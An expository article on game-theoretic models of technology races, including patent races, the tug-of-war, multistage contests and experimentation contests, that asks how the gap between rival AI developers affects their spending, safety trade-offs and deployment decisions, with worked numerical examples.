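# How the gap between rivals in an AI race affects what they invest and how safe the race is

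## What it means for rivals in a technology race to be close

A technology race is a competition in which several developers work toward the same goal and whoever reaches it first takes most of the reward. Drug makers race for patents. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a satellite into orbit, and today a handful of companies are racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, at first to work out how much firms would spend on research and whether a leader would end up without competitors. Many newer models add the risk that the technology causes a disaster, meaning an accident that harms every developer and not only the one that caused it.

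When one developer catches up with another that has been ahead, it is not obvious whether each will spend more than before, or whether the race will become less safe. The economist Rasmusen called a version of the spending question the Avis question, after the car-rental firm that advertised that it was number two and therefore tried harder. He listed several plausible but conflicting guesses: the follower gets discouraged and slows down, the leader gets complacent and slows down, or the lead makes no difference.

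The heads of AI companies have tied their own conduct on safety to that of their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two firms deciding when to stop.

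### The race as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves they can make and the payoffs that follow. A race also unfolds over time, so modelling it requires a summary of where things stand at each moment, which theorists call the state. In most race models, the state is how much each player has learned or built so far.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, offers a clear example. One case he had in mind was the sequencing of the human genome: when the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the older project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. His model has two firms. Firm 1 holds a stock of knowledge z₁ and chooses its effort u₁, the rate at which it acquires more. Knowledge decays at a rate δ as people leave or forget, so

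dz₁/dt = u₁ − δz₁

The firm's chance of making the discovery in the next instant, given that nobody has made it yet, is

h₁ = λu₁ + γz₁^ψ

The u₁ term is the contribution of today's work, and the z₁ term is the contribution of everything the firm learned earlier. The other letters set how much each counts. The first firm to make the discovery receives a prize, and the loser gets nothing or a smaller sum from imitation. Effort costs money, and doubling it more than doubles the cost. Both firms value a later prize less than an earlier one. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a prize ten years away is worth about 61 percent of its face value. A firm therefore has some reason to hurry even without a rival.

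If γ is zero, past work has no effect on the chance of success. Several of the earliest models had this feature. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

Once knowledge does count, there is a leader (the player ahead), a laggard (the player behind) and a gap between them. The unit of the gap varies widely between models. Fudenberg and colleagues count the time each firm has spent on research. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, place each player on one of three levels of knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each firm choose a speed between zero and one and define its capability as its accumulated speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares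 the dates at which AI companies will reach a milestone.

A firm that leads in any of these units can still lose. A rival with less experience can get lucky, or it can finish a preliminary step first and suddenly become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. The gap also does not always describe the whole situation. Two firms that are level at the start of a race have the same gap as two that are level just short of the finish, but there is no reason to expect both pairs to behave the same way. Firms in Doraszelski's model accordingly respond to both stocks of knowledge, not just the difference between them.

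Theorists usually predict what players will do by looking for a Markov perfect equilibrium. A Markov strategy is a rule that picks a player's move from the current state alone, such as "if I am two steps behind, spend this much". The strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if no player could do better, from any state of the race, by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend the concept as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and because it has players ignore the past except where it affects the current state. The concept also reduces the number of equilibria, which can be very large in games played over time.

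The restriction to Markov strategies limits how well the model can represent restraint between rivals. A Markov player cannot promise "I will go slowly for as long as you have gone slowly", because it can respond to a rival's past speed only to the extent that this speed is reflected in the rival's present capability. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also examine equilibria in which firms may base their choices on the whole history of the race.

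### Effort, safety and the decision to deploy

People who call a race "intense" may be referring to the total effort of all players, how each player divides its effort between speed and safety, or players' willingness to deploy a technology now when waiting would make it safer. These can change independently.

Gan has each AI company split its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The shares must add up to one, but a company can do more capability research without cutting safety by using less computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model this is the only way to do it, because the safety share is fixed at 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues leave effort out of their model. Their players gain knowledge at a fixed average rate and at no cost, and choose only whether to deploy and how advanced a version to deploy. Such a race can become much more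 dangerous without any increase in spending.

The risk also depends on which firm increases its effort. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the more advanced of the two firms, so extra effort by the laggard adds no danger of its own until the laggard takes the lead. Total industry spending would therefore be a poor measure of risk in that model.

How, then, could a harder race become a less safe one? There are three routes.

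One harm from racing is the loss of calendar time for safety work, some of which takes months however hard a developer pushes on capability. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a safety threshold, a level of capability below which there is no risk. The threshold rises at a constant speed, which is lower than the firms' top speed. If both firms advance at top speed, their technology moves steadily further beyond what anyone knows how to make safe.

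Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With his illustrative numbers, a company takes 18 months to get through this period if it uses half its computing power for capability research, and 22.1 months if it uses a quarter. Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month, and each unit divides the danger at any given level of capability by about 2.7, so the four extra months make the last steps roughly 30 percent less dangerous. But the slower company also spends longer with each risky system in use. Because of this longer exposure, going faster would be safer in Gan's calibration if nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime.

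Another route is the diversion of resources. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give each state a research capability xᵢ and let it choose a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Here the safety level is a probability, namely the chance that the technology works without disaster if that state wins and uses it. Safety comes straight out of performance:

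kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ

A state that gives up 0.1 of safety gains 0.1 of performance, but if it wins, the risk of disaster is ten percentage points higher. The temptation to make this trade grows with enmity, which is how much worse a rival's safe win is for a state than its own win. The one-for-one exchange is a harsh assumption, but it isolates the mechanism most people mean by cutting corners.

The remaining route is riskier deployment. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a player at the middle level of knowledge can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A player that reaches the top level can deploy without any risk, so the danger comes only from deploying before then.

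### Why extra performance is worth most at a tie

One piece of mathematics explains why so many people expect close rivals to push hardest. It is the logistic contest function, which turns a difference in performance into a chance of winning:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the performance of player i and its rival j, and exp is the exponential function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. When m is zero, the winner is random, regardless of performance. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, even with a tiny lead.

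Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this form with battles in mind, where an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The form can also be justified as a model of luck. Suppose each contestant's result is its performance plus a random shock, and the higher result wins. If the shocks are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the chance of winning is exactly the formula above, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*. A low m then means that luck affects the outcome far more than performance does.

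Early work on the atomic bomb is an example of low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and no government could tell what another year of work would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the results of further work were much more predictable.

How much, then, does a player gain by performing slightly better? Differentiating the formula with respect to kᵢ gives

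marginal gain = m · P · (1 − P)

P and 1 − P are the two players' chances of winning. Because they add up to one, their product is largest when both are one half, which happens when the players are tied. The table shows the marginal gain for three values of m.

| Gap in performance | Leader's chance of winning (m = 1) | Marginal gain, m = 1 | Marginal gain, m = 0.25 | Marginal gain, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
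| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.0007 |

If the prize is worth 100 and m is 1, a little more performance brings in 25 per unit at a tie, 10.5 at a gap of 2 and 1.8 at a gap of 4. When performance costs 10 per unit, tied players buy more, players two units apart gain almost nothing by buying more, and players four units apart stop. Higher decisiveness raises the incentive near a tie but makes it fall faster as the gap grows, so at a gap of 4 the most decisive of the three races offers the least incentive to invest.

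Whether rivals are close therefore depends on the gap multiplied by m, not on the number of months or benchmark points alone. Gan's calibration sets m at 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Against a single rival, a company with that lead would still gain 82 percent as much from one more month as it would at a tie, so a year apart is close by this standard. However, Gan did not measure this value of m. He chose it so that three competing companies would race at the speed he had assumed for them.

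Hirshleifer showed that under this formula the marginal gain from effort is always the same for both sides, so the formula alone cannot determine whether the leader or the laggard works harder. The peak in marginal gain at a tie is also specific to this formula. If the chance of winning depends instead on the ratio of efforts, in the simplest version as C₁/(C₁ + C₂), and the rival spends 100, a player's first unit of effort adds about one percentage point to its chance of winning, while a further unit at a tie adds only a quarter of a point.

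The arithmetic of the tie supports the view that rivals spend most when they are level. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) derived this result for a race that unfolds over time. Competing views each change one of its assumptions. If nobody knows whether the goal is reachable, a rival's progress is also evidence that it is, so it can encourage a laggard as well as discourage it, as in a 2019 model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir. If players can improve performance by giving up safety, they give up the most when they are tied, and a close race is the least safe. If a player can gamble on a technology it does not yet understand, the greater danger may be a capable rival who has fallen behind and would gamble less after catching up. And if a disaster would ruin the leader along with everyone else, the leader may prefer to stop and wait, even with a rival closing in.

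## The view that rivals spend most when they are level

The logistic formula describes a single contest in which each side chooses its performance once. Racing firms choose repeatedly, and each knows that it can win back lost ground later with more effort. Harris and Vickers studied how this foresight affects effort and found that effort peaks when the rivals are level and that the leader works harder than the laggard.

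### A best-of-three contest

Two players compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to win two rounds. In each round both players choose a stake, neither gets its stake back, and a player's chance of winning the round equals its share of the total staked. A player who stakes three times as much as its rival therefore wins the round three times out of four. A player's best stake depends on what the later scores are worth, so the solution starts at the last possible round and works backward.

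At 1–1, the next round decides the contest. A player who stakes a against a rival's b can expect

a/(a + b) − a

At the best stake, adding slightly more would raise the expected prize by as much as the cost, so b/(a + b)² = 1. Both players face the same problem, so a = b and each stakes 1/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and being at 1–1 is worth only 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each.

At 1–0, the players no longer have the same reason to win the round. The leader collects 1 if it wins and drops back to 1–1, worth 1/4, if it loses. Winning the round is therefore worth 3/4 to the leader. The laggard reaches 1–1 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so the round is worth only 1/4 to the laggard. For a round worth A to one player and B to the other, the same calculation gives the stakes

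a = A²B/(A + B)² and b = AB²/(A + B)²

At 1–0, the leader spends 9/64 and the laggard 3/64. The leader wins the round three times out of four and the whole contest seven times out of eight. Once expected spending is subtracted, this position is worth 43/64 to the leader and 1/64 to the laggard.

At 0–0, the winner of the round moves to a position worth 43/64 and the loser to one worth 1/64. The difference is 42/64 for both players, and each spends a quarter of it, about 0.164.

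| Score | What winning the round is worth | Stakes | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.66 to each player | 0.164 each | 0.33 |
| 1–0 | 0.75 to the leader, 0.25 to the laggard | 0.141 and 0.047 | 0.19 |
| 1–1 | 1 to each player | 0.25 each | 0.50 |

A player who loses the first round cuts its stake by more than two thirds because its chance of winning has shrunk. This is called the discouragement effect. The leader then spends a little less too, since it faces a weaker opponent.

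The laggard holds back at 1–0 because winning that round would only take it to 1–1, where the most expensive round is played. Needing two wins when the leader needs one is not enough to discourage it. Suppose the players agreed to settle a score of 1–1 by tossing a coin. Reaching 1–1 would then be worth 1/2 to each player, so the round at 1–0 would be worth 1/2 to both. Each would spend 1/8, even though the laggard would still have to win twice.

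*On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) reviews the many contests of this kind that economists have studied since. Klumpp and Polborn, for example, studied American presidential primaries, where candidates typically spend a large share of their money on the first few states. The best-of-three contest shows a mild version of this pattern. Players spend more on the first round than on the second because winning the first raises their chance of the prize from 50 to 87.5 percent.

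### The tug-of-war

In the main model of Harris and Vickers, firms A and B compete along a row of positions, with A's goal at one end and B's at the other. The race starts somewhere in between. In each round, A chooses an effort rate x and B chooses an effort rate y. The time until each firm's next breakthrough is random, with an average of 1/x for A and 1/y for B. Whichever firm has its breakthrough first moves the race one position toward its own goal. The race ends when it reaches either goal, so the number of rounds is not fixed.

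Harris and Vickers assumed exponentially distributed waiting times, so A wins the round with probability x/(x + y) and the round lasts 1/(x + y) on average. Both firms pay for their effort until the round ends. As Hammond recounts, they proved that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists for a fairly broad class of cost functions and solved one case in full, where an effort of x costs x² per unit of time.

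That case takes only a few lines. Number the positions so that higher numbers are closer to A's goal, and write Vᵢ for what position i is worth to A. Then

Vᵢ = (xᵢVᵢ₊₁ + yᵢVᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ²) / (xᵢ + yᵢ)

A raises its effort until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when 2xᵢ = Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ. Putting this back into the first equation gives

xᵢ² = 2xᵢ₋₁yᵢ

and the same steps for firm B give yᵢ² = 2xᵢyᵢ₊₁. Now shift A's equation up by one position, so that it reads xᵢ₊₁² = 2xᵢyᵢ₊₁. The right-hand sides are identical, so xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ. In words, a leader who has just gained another step works exactly as hard as the laggard was working before that step. It also follows that the ratio of the leader's effort to the laggard's doubles with every step.

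On a course with an exact midpoint, and with each firm's effort there set to 100, the equations give the following.

| Leader's distance from the midpoint | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total | Leader's chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 step | 100 | 50 | 150 | 67% |
| 2 steps | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 80% |
| 3 steps | 12.5 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 89% |

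In this model, only the laggard cuts its effort when the race is one step from the midpoint. The leader keeps up its full effort because a setback would return it to the tie, where the two together spend most. Two or three steps out, the leader can relax because its rival barely resists, though it still outspends that rival by a widening ratio. With total effort down by 93 percent, each round takes about fourteen times as long as it did at the tie.

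Effort can also peak away from the midpoint. Computer simulations by Harris and Vickers suggested that, for some cost functions, the game has one symmetric equilibrium and a family of asymmetric ones. Hammond proved something similar for his own version of the game, played on an endless line. Every equilibrium of this type has a "battlefield" where both players stake heavily, and stakes fall quickly on either side of it, but the battlefield can lie at any position. Where rivals compete hardest can therefore depend on where each expects the other to stake heavily, as well as on who has made more progress.

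Harris and Vickers also studied a race to a fixed number of wins, such as best-of-three. They could prove their results for this race only under certain conditions. In the examples they computed, the effort of level players rose and fell sharply as the number of wins each still needed went from one to ten. Level rivals may therefore not compete hard, even in models built to show that they do.

### What happens when the laggard catches up

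Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied how a firm responds when its rival catches up. In their model, two firms race to complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish both wins a prize W. A firm's speed p is its chance per unit of time of completing its current stage, and going faster gets steadily more expensive. Each firm knows immediately when the other completes a stage.

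Let V₁₀ be what the race is worth to a firm that has completed one stage while its rival has completed none, V₁₁ what it is worth when both have completed one, and so on. Each firm chooses the speed at which the marginal cost of speed equals its gain from success:

- for a firm in the second stage with its rival level, W − V₁₁
- for a leader, W − V₁₀
- for a laggard, V₁₁ − V₀₁
- for either firm at the start, V₁₀ − V₀₀

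Being ahead is worth more than being level (V₁₀ > V₁₁), so a leader gains less from finishing than a firm that is level. When the laggard catches up, the former leader therefore has more to gain from finishing, and the former laggard is now one success away from the prize. Each firm also spends more because the other does. Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always spends more than the laggard, and that both spend more if the laggard draws level.

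The equations are easy to solve when cost is the square of speed and there are no fixed costs or discounting. On a scale where each firm's speed is 100 when both are in the second stage, each starts the race at 54. When one firm finishes the research stage and enters the second, it speeds up slightly to 57 and its rival slows to 38. If the rival then catches up, both go to 100, and their combined speed more than doubles, from 95 to 200.

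Firms' responses are less predictable when one first pulls ahead. The leader is closer to the prize, which gives an impatient firm a reason to speed up, but it also faces a slower opponent, which gives it a reason to slow down. The leader sped up in most of the parameter combinations that Grossman and Shapiro simulated with the laggard still active. The laggard never sped up in these simulations, although they showed algebraically that it could. The laggard may also quit. A level firm's position is always worth less than half the prize, so when fixed costs are high, a firm can sensibly enter the race and abandon it as soon as it falls behind.

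One arrangement they examined was a licence under which the leader shares its intermediate result with the laggard. Such a licence would bring the firms level, and both would then spend the most unless they also agreed to limit their effort. A leak or theft that brought a laggard level would have the same effect.

### When a small lead ends the race

In the tug-of-war, the laggard's effort shrinks gradually, but Fudenberg and colleagues showed that it can also stop at once. Suppose that a firm's chance of making a discovery depends only on how long it has been doing research, that one firm working alone could expect a profit, and that two firms would both expect a loss if neither ever quit. The firm that started first, even by a day, will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying is profitable whatever its rival does. The later firm anticipates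 this and drops out immediately.

They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. The later firm may have almost as good a chance as its rival of making the discovery first, but it has no prospect of becoming the favourite.

The chance to leapfrog by making a preliminary invention first can restore that prospect. In one version of the model, it does so only for a limited time. Eventually the leader has so much experience that it would stay in the race even if the laggard made the preliminary invention first. If neither firm has made it by then and the race still cannot support both firms, the laggard leaves.

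Slow information has a similar effect. In another of their models, a firm can rest, advance one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it learns what its rival did only after the period is over. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that got further takes the prize, and exact ties are settled at random. Take a prize of 100, a cost of 4 for one step and 10 for a sprint, and a leader who is one step from the finish:

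- If the rivals are level, both sprint, and they spend 20 between them.
- If the laggard is one step behind, neither firm can afford to be predictable. A leader who always took the cheap step would invite the laggard to sprint and draw even, while a leader who always sprinted would scare the laggard off and waste its money. In equilibrium the leader sprints 80 percent of the time and the laggard quits 88 percent of the time. Their expected spending is 10.
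- If the laggard is two steps behind, it quits, and the leader spends 4 on the cheap step.

The shorter the delay before firms learn of each other's progress, the smaller the lead that drives the laggard out. As the delay approaches zero, only exactly level firms compete. Secrecy keeps the laggard in the race because it may gain ground before the leader reacts. A larger prize makes level firms invest heavily for more of the race, but it does not bring back a rival that is two steps behind.

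*To Fight or to Give Up?*, a later paper by other theorists, finds the same abrupt drop in contests won by whoever is ahead at a fixed deadline. Effort is high while the players are level and collapses quickly once one takes the lead, so a bigger prize does not always increase total effort.

A distant laggard stays in a race if it has a way to skip steps. In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can pursue either standard innovation or an unconventional kind that puts a laggard ahead of the leader after a single success. If they can pursue only the standard kind, they work hardest when the gap is small. When the unconventional kind gets cheaper, laggards work harder at large gaps, but both firms work less at small ones. This is because falling far behind does less harm and moving far ahead brings less profit.

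The laggard in a race does not always give way to the leader. Celera started the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog, but according to Doraszelski (2003) it completed a draft in 2000 and beat the Human Genome Project. He pointed out that the models of multistage races at the time could not explain this, because in them the laggard gives way.

### Races without a finish line

A more basic objection is that the models above end when someone wins, whereas many firms compete for as long as they exist. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) modelled two firms that innovate repeatedly, and defined the gap as the difference in how many innovations each has made. He found that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests to secure a lasting lead once it is far enough ahead, and it also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead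 and to avoid falling so far back that it can never catch up.

When a race has no final prize, the closest thing to one is a lead so large that the other firm stops contesting it. Suppose this happens at a gap of four innovations. A leader three ahead can reach that gap with its next success. A leader one ahead needs three successes in a row to reach it without losing a round, and losing the next round would make the firms level again. If each round is a coin toss, the chance of reaching it without a loss is one half from a gap of three and one eighth from a gap of one. An extra innovation is easily lost again when the firms are nearly level, but at a gap of three it changes how the rival behaves from then on.

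The laggard at a gap of three is in the opposite position, since one more failure shuts it out. It therefore has a reason to compete hard at a point where a laggard in the tug-of-war would have almost given up. Its resistance also gives the leader a reason to try hard, whereas a leader near its goal in the tug-of-war can ease off because nobody is trying to stop it.

The strength of this objection depends on details that are hard to observe. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) finds that small changes in the parameters of an endless race determine whether the theory predicts continuing competition or an entrenched leader. Participants in the paper's laboratory experiment still invested most when rivals were close.

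Harris and Vickers themselves returned to the question of who works harder. In Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, the question is whether the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink. A little algebra shows what is at issue. Let L(n) and F(n) be what a gap of n is worth to the leader and the laggard. The next success widens the gap to n + 1 if the leader has it, and narrows it to n − 1 if the laggard does. Success is therefore worth L(n + 1) − L(n − 1) to the leader and F(n − 1) − F(n + 1) to the laggard. The leader has more to gain when

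L(n + 1) + F(n + 1) > L(n − 1) + F(n − 1)

which means that the two firms together are better off further apart. In the best-of-three contest at 1–0, the players' combined payoff is 1 if the leader wins the round and 1/2 if the laggard does, so the leader stakes more. Settling 1–1 with a coin toss makes the combined payoff 1 in either case, and the stakes become equal.

Budd and his co-authors found that competition tends to move toward positions where the firms' joint payoffs, meaning their combined profits minus the cost of their effort, are greater. A monopolist usually earns more than two equal competitors do together, which favours the leader. A gap wide enough for both firms to reduce their effort also raises joint payoffs, because it saves costs.

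But the pattern of effort also depends on how the firms expect the competition to develop, which in turn depends on their effort. In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues found that this feedback can be strong enough to produce equilibria in which the laggard works harder, even when every other influence favours the leader. Leaders therefore do not outwork laggards in every competition between two firms. The finding holds most securely when the only prize comes at the end and the firms spend most on competing for it when they are level.

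### What level firms earn in the meantime

When firms sell products while they race, their incentive to move ahead depends on how much they earn when they are level. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built this into a model in which leaders and laggards both advance one step at a time. In this model, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much the innovation would raise its profit.

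Suppose a leader earns 100 a year and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms might earn 50 each if competition is soft and they avoid undercutting each other, or close to zero if they compete fiercely. A level firm that pulls ahead then gains 50 a year under soft competition and about 100 under fierce competition. A laggard that draws level gains 50 under soft competition and almost nothing under fierce competition, apart from the chance to take the lead later.

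Fiercer competition in the product market therefore makes level firms innovate more, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect, and makes laggards innovate less, which they call the Schumpeterian effect. Together, the effects predict that innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger. This is because more industries contain level firms when competition is soft, and those firms respond to extra competition by innovating. As competition becomes fierce, more industries have a leader and a laggard, and extra competition discourages the laggard from innovating.

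They tested this with patents granted to 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited more often, and they used profit margins to measure competition. They found the predicted inverted U and estimated that innovation peaks where the average margin is about 5 percent of sales. They still found it when they isolated changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market.

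Two of their other findings concern the gap more directly. The average technological distance between leaders and laggards grew with competition, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closer together. This is good evidence that closeness changes how firms respond to competition, but weaker evidence about investment. When they measured research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant. They also compared industries rather than following individual firms as the gap between rivals changed.

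AI developers sell each generation of models long before anyone reaches a final goal, so the profits from those sales matter to them too. If equally good models drive prices down to cost, a level developer has a strong reason to get ahead, and a laggard gains little by matching the leader. If equally good developers can each charge well above cost, perhaps because they serve different customers, the laggard can have the stronger reason to invest. For example, if a sole leader earns 100, a laggard earns nothing, and level developers earn 60 each, the laggard would gain 60 by catching up, while the leader would lose only 40.

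### Impatience and unequal stakes

The tug-of-war results also assume that firms care little about how soon they win. Hammond's review includes several models in which timing matters. Agastya and McAfee found equilibria in which effort rises again near the end of the contest, because a prize that is about to arrive is worth more than a distant one. Häfner and Konrad studied a tug-of-war between teams, in which a different member supplies the effort at each position. The leading team puts in more effort when members care almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, and the trailing team puts in more when they care much less about later rewards. Nobody knows how heavily AI developers discount a prize that may be years away, so theory alone cannot settle whether the leader or the trailing developer should work harder.

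Being level on progress also matters less if one side wants the prize more. In Hammond's endless game, equilibria with a battlefield exist only if the two players' prizes differ by at most about one part in ten thousand. On a long but finite course, a difference of that size is enough to change which player dominates. A player with slightly more to gain stakes slightly more in every round. The advantage accumulates over many rounds, and the other player, foreseeing this, stakes almost nothing.

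This extreme sensitivity arises in very long contests, and its degree depends on the rules. Hammond (2025), in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, added rounds decided by pure luck and found that the amount of luck and the effect of spending on the odds both change how unequal the prizes can be before a real fight becomes impossible. When he took luck to its limit, so that progress became a continuous random drift, any difference in prizes ruled out a real fight. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a continuous version of the Harris and Vickers race, allows for unequal players and still produces the discouragement effect in the cases with exact solutions. Two developers with equally capable models may therefore not be in a close race if one has more to gain from winning and both know it.

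## The view that a rival's progress can encourage as well as discourage

In the races described so far, everyone knows that the goal is reachable, so a rival's success is bad news for anyone behind. Developers of a new technology often don't know whether theirs is. When one of them gets halfway, the others learn that they are behind, but also that getting halfway is possible.

In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) model both effects of a rival's progress. A laggard may become more willing to work once a rival has shown that the goal is feasible, which they call the encouragement effect. They call the discouragement effect from the tug-of-war the competition effect. Choi had already noted in 1991 that a competitor's success can make a firm more optimistic about its own work, as Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) point out in *Contests for Experimentation*. The 2019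 model adds a third party who knows each player's progress and decides when to disclose it to them.

### Two stages, one of which may be impossible

Two players compete to complete Stage A and then Stage B. Stage A may be impossible, and both players initially put the probability that it is possible at p_A. If it is possible, a player working at effort x, between 0 and 1, completes it at rate λx. Stage B is certainly possible once Stage A is done, and a player completes it at rate μx. Effort costs cx per unit of time, and everyone discounts the future at rate r. The first player to complete Stage B wins a prize R_B, and the contest ends. The contest's designer can also offer an award R_A for completing Stage A.

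Neither player sees the other's effort or progress. The designer sees progress but not effort, and commits in advance to a rule for announcing that progress. Bimpikis and colleagues had prize contests in mind, such as Netflix's offer of $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations. Netflix's first progress prize required a 1 percent improvement, which corresponds to Stage A.

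The examples below use c = 1, μ = 0.5, λ = 2 and r = 0.1, with time in years. At full effort, Stage A takes an average of six months if it is possible, and Stage B takes an average of two years.

### Losing confidence while nobody succeeds

A player who works without success cannot tell bad luck from an impossible task, so its confidence falls. If progress is public, the belief p that Stage A is possible changes at the rate

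dp/dt = −p(1 − p)λ(x₁ + x₂)

Both players' efforts appear because a rival's failure is as informative as one's own. If progress is secret, player 1's belief changes at the rate

dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(λx₁ + μq)

Here q is the probability that the rival has already completed Stage A, given that Stage A is possible. Player 1 no longer sees the rival fail at Stage A. It sees only that nobody has claimed the final prize, which is weak evidence that nobody has completed Stage A.

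The table shows both beliefs for two players who start at 50 percent and work at full effort.

| Time without success | Belief that Stage A is possible, progress public | Same belief, progress secret | Suspicion that the rival has completed it (q), progress secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 months | 27% | 37% | 38% |
| 6 months | 12% | 25% | 60% |

Secrecy slows the loss of confidence, but it gives each player a growing reason to fear that the other is ahead.

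### When the laggard keeps going

When one player completes Stage A and the other hears about it, the laggard becomes certain that the stage can be completed. It then has to decide whether the race is still worth staying in.

The answer depends on what the laggard would gain by catching up. When both players are in Stage B, each pays c and wins at a rate of μ, and each loses everything if the other wins first. The value V of being in this position satisfies

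rV = μ(R_B − V) − μV − c

which gives V = (μR_B − c)/(2μ + r). Full effort takes the laggard there at a rate of λ and costs c, so the laggard works only if λV is at least c. Rearranging gives the condition for staying in the race:

R_B ≥ (c/μ)(1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 2 × 1.55 = 3.1. The leader needs only μR_B ≥ c, or a prize of at least 2. There are therefore three cases:

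- If the prize is below 2, nobody finishes, because even the leader would lose money on Stage B.
- If it is between 2 and 3.1, the leader continues and the laggard quits.
- If it is above 3.1, both work at full effort until one of them wins.

The 3.1 is the sum of 2 for stage B, 1 for stage A, and 0.1 to make up for the delay before the prize arrives. Stage A costs only 0.5 on average, but this is doubled because a laggard who catches up still wins only half the time.

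A player with no rival who knew that Stage A was possible would start work for any prize above 2.6. So when the prize is between 2.6 and 3.1, the laggard quits only because a rival is ahead, which is purely the discouragement effect.

The encouragement effect appears when the prize is 4. A player with no rival would then work on Stage A only if it thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that the stage was possible. A player that put the chance at 20 percent would stay out. If it heard that someone else had completed Stage A, it would enter the race, even though it would start a full stage behind.

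Which effect is stronger depends on how much the player doubted the goal beforehand. For a lone player with belief p, a unit of effort on Stage A brings in pλ(μR_B − c)/(μ + r) on average. For a laggard behind a leader, it brings in λ(μR_B − c)/(2μ + r). The laggard's return is higher when

p < (μ + r)/(2μ + r)

In the example, the right-hand side is 55 percent and does not depend on the size of the prize. So following a successful rival is more attractive than working alone to a player who thought the goal was probably impossible, and less attractive to one who was already confident it was possible.

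A rival's progress can also reveal that the prize is worth more than a player thought. In *Fighting for Lemons*, each player has private information about the value of a prize that is worth the same to both. Losing a round suggests that the rival thinks the prize is valuable, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind. Total incentives to compete are therefore stronger when this information is private than when it is public.

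### How long players keep trying

Before anyone completes Stage A, each player works at full effort up to a cutoff time and then gives up. When progress is public, the cutoff comes when the belief has fallen to

p* = c / (λ(R_A + L))

where L is what it is worth to be in Stage B while the rival is still in Stage A. With both players working, the belief takes this long to fall from p_A to p*:

t = (1/2λ) · ln[ (1 − p*)/p* · p_A/(1 − p_A) ]

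These formulas apply when the final prize is just enough to keep the leader working (2 in the example) or to keep both players working (3.1). With a final prize of 3.1 and an award of 1 for Stage A, L is 0.60 and p* is 31 percent. Players who start at 50 percent reach that point after about ten weeks.

If there is a single grand prize R and no news of progress, players stop at the time when

p · [ q(μR − c)/(2μ + r) + (1 − q)(μR − c)/(μ + r) ] = c/λ

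The bracketed term is the value of completing Stage A at the last moment. With probability q, the rival has already completed Stage A and the two will compete for the prize. Otherwise, the rival is about to give up, which leaves the player alone in Stage B.

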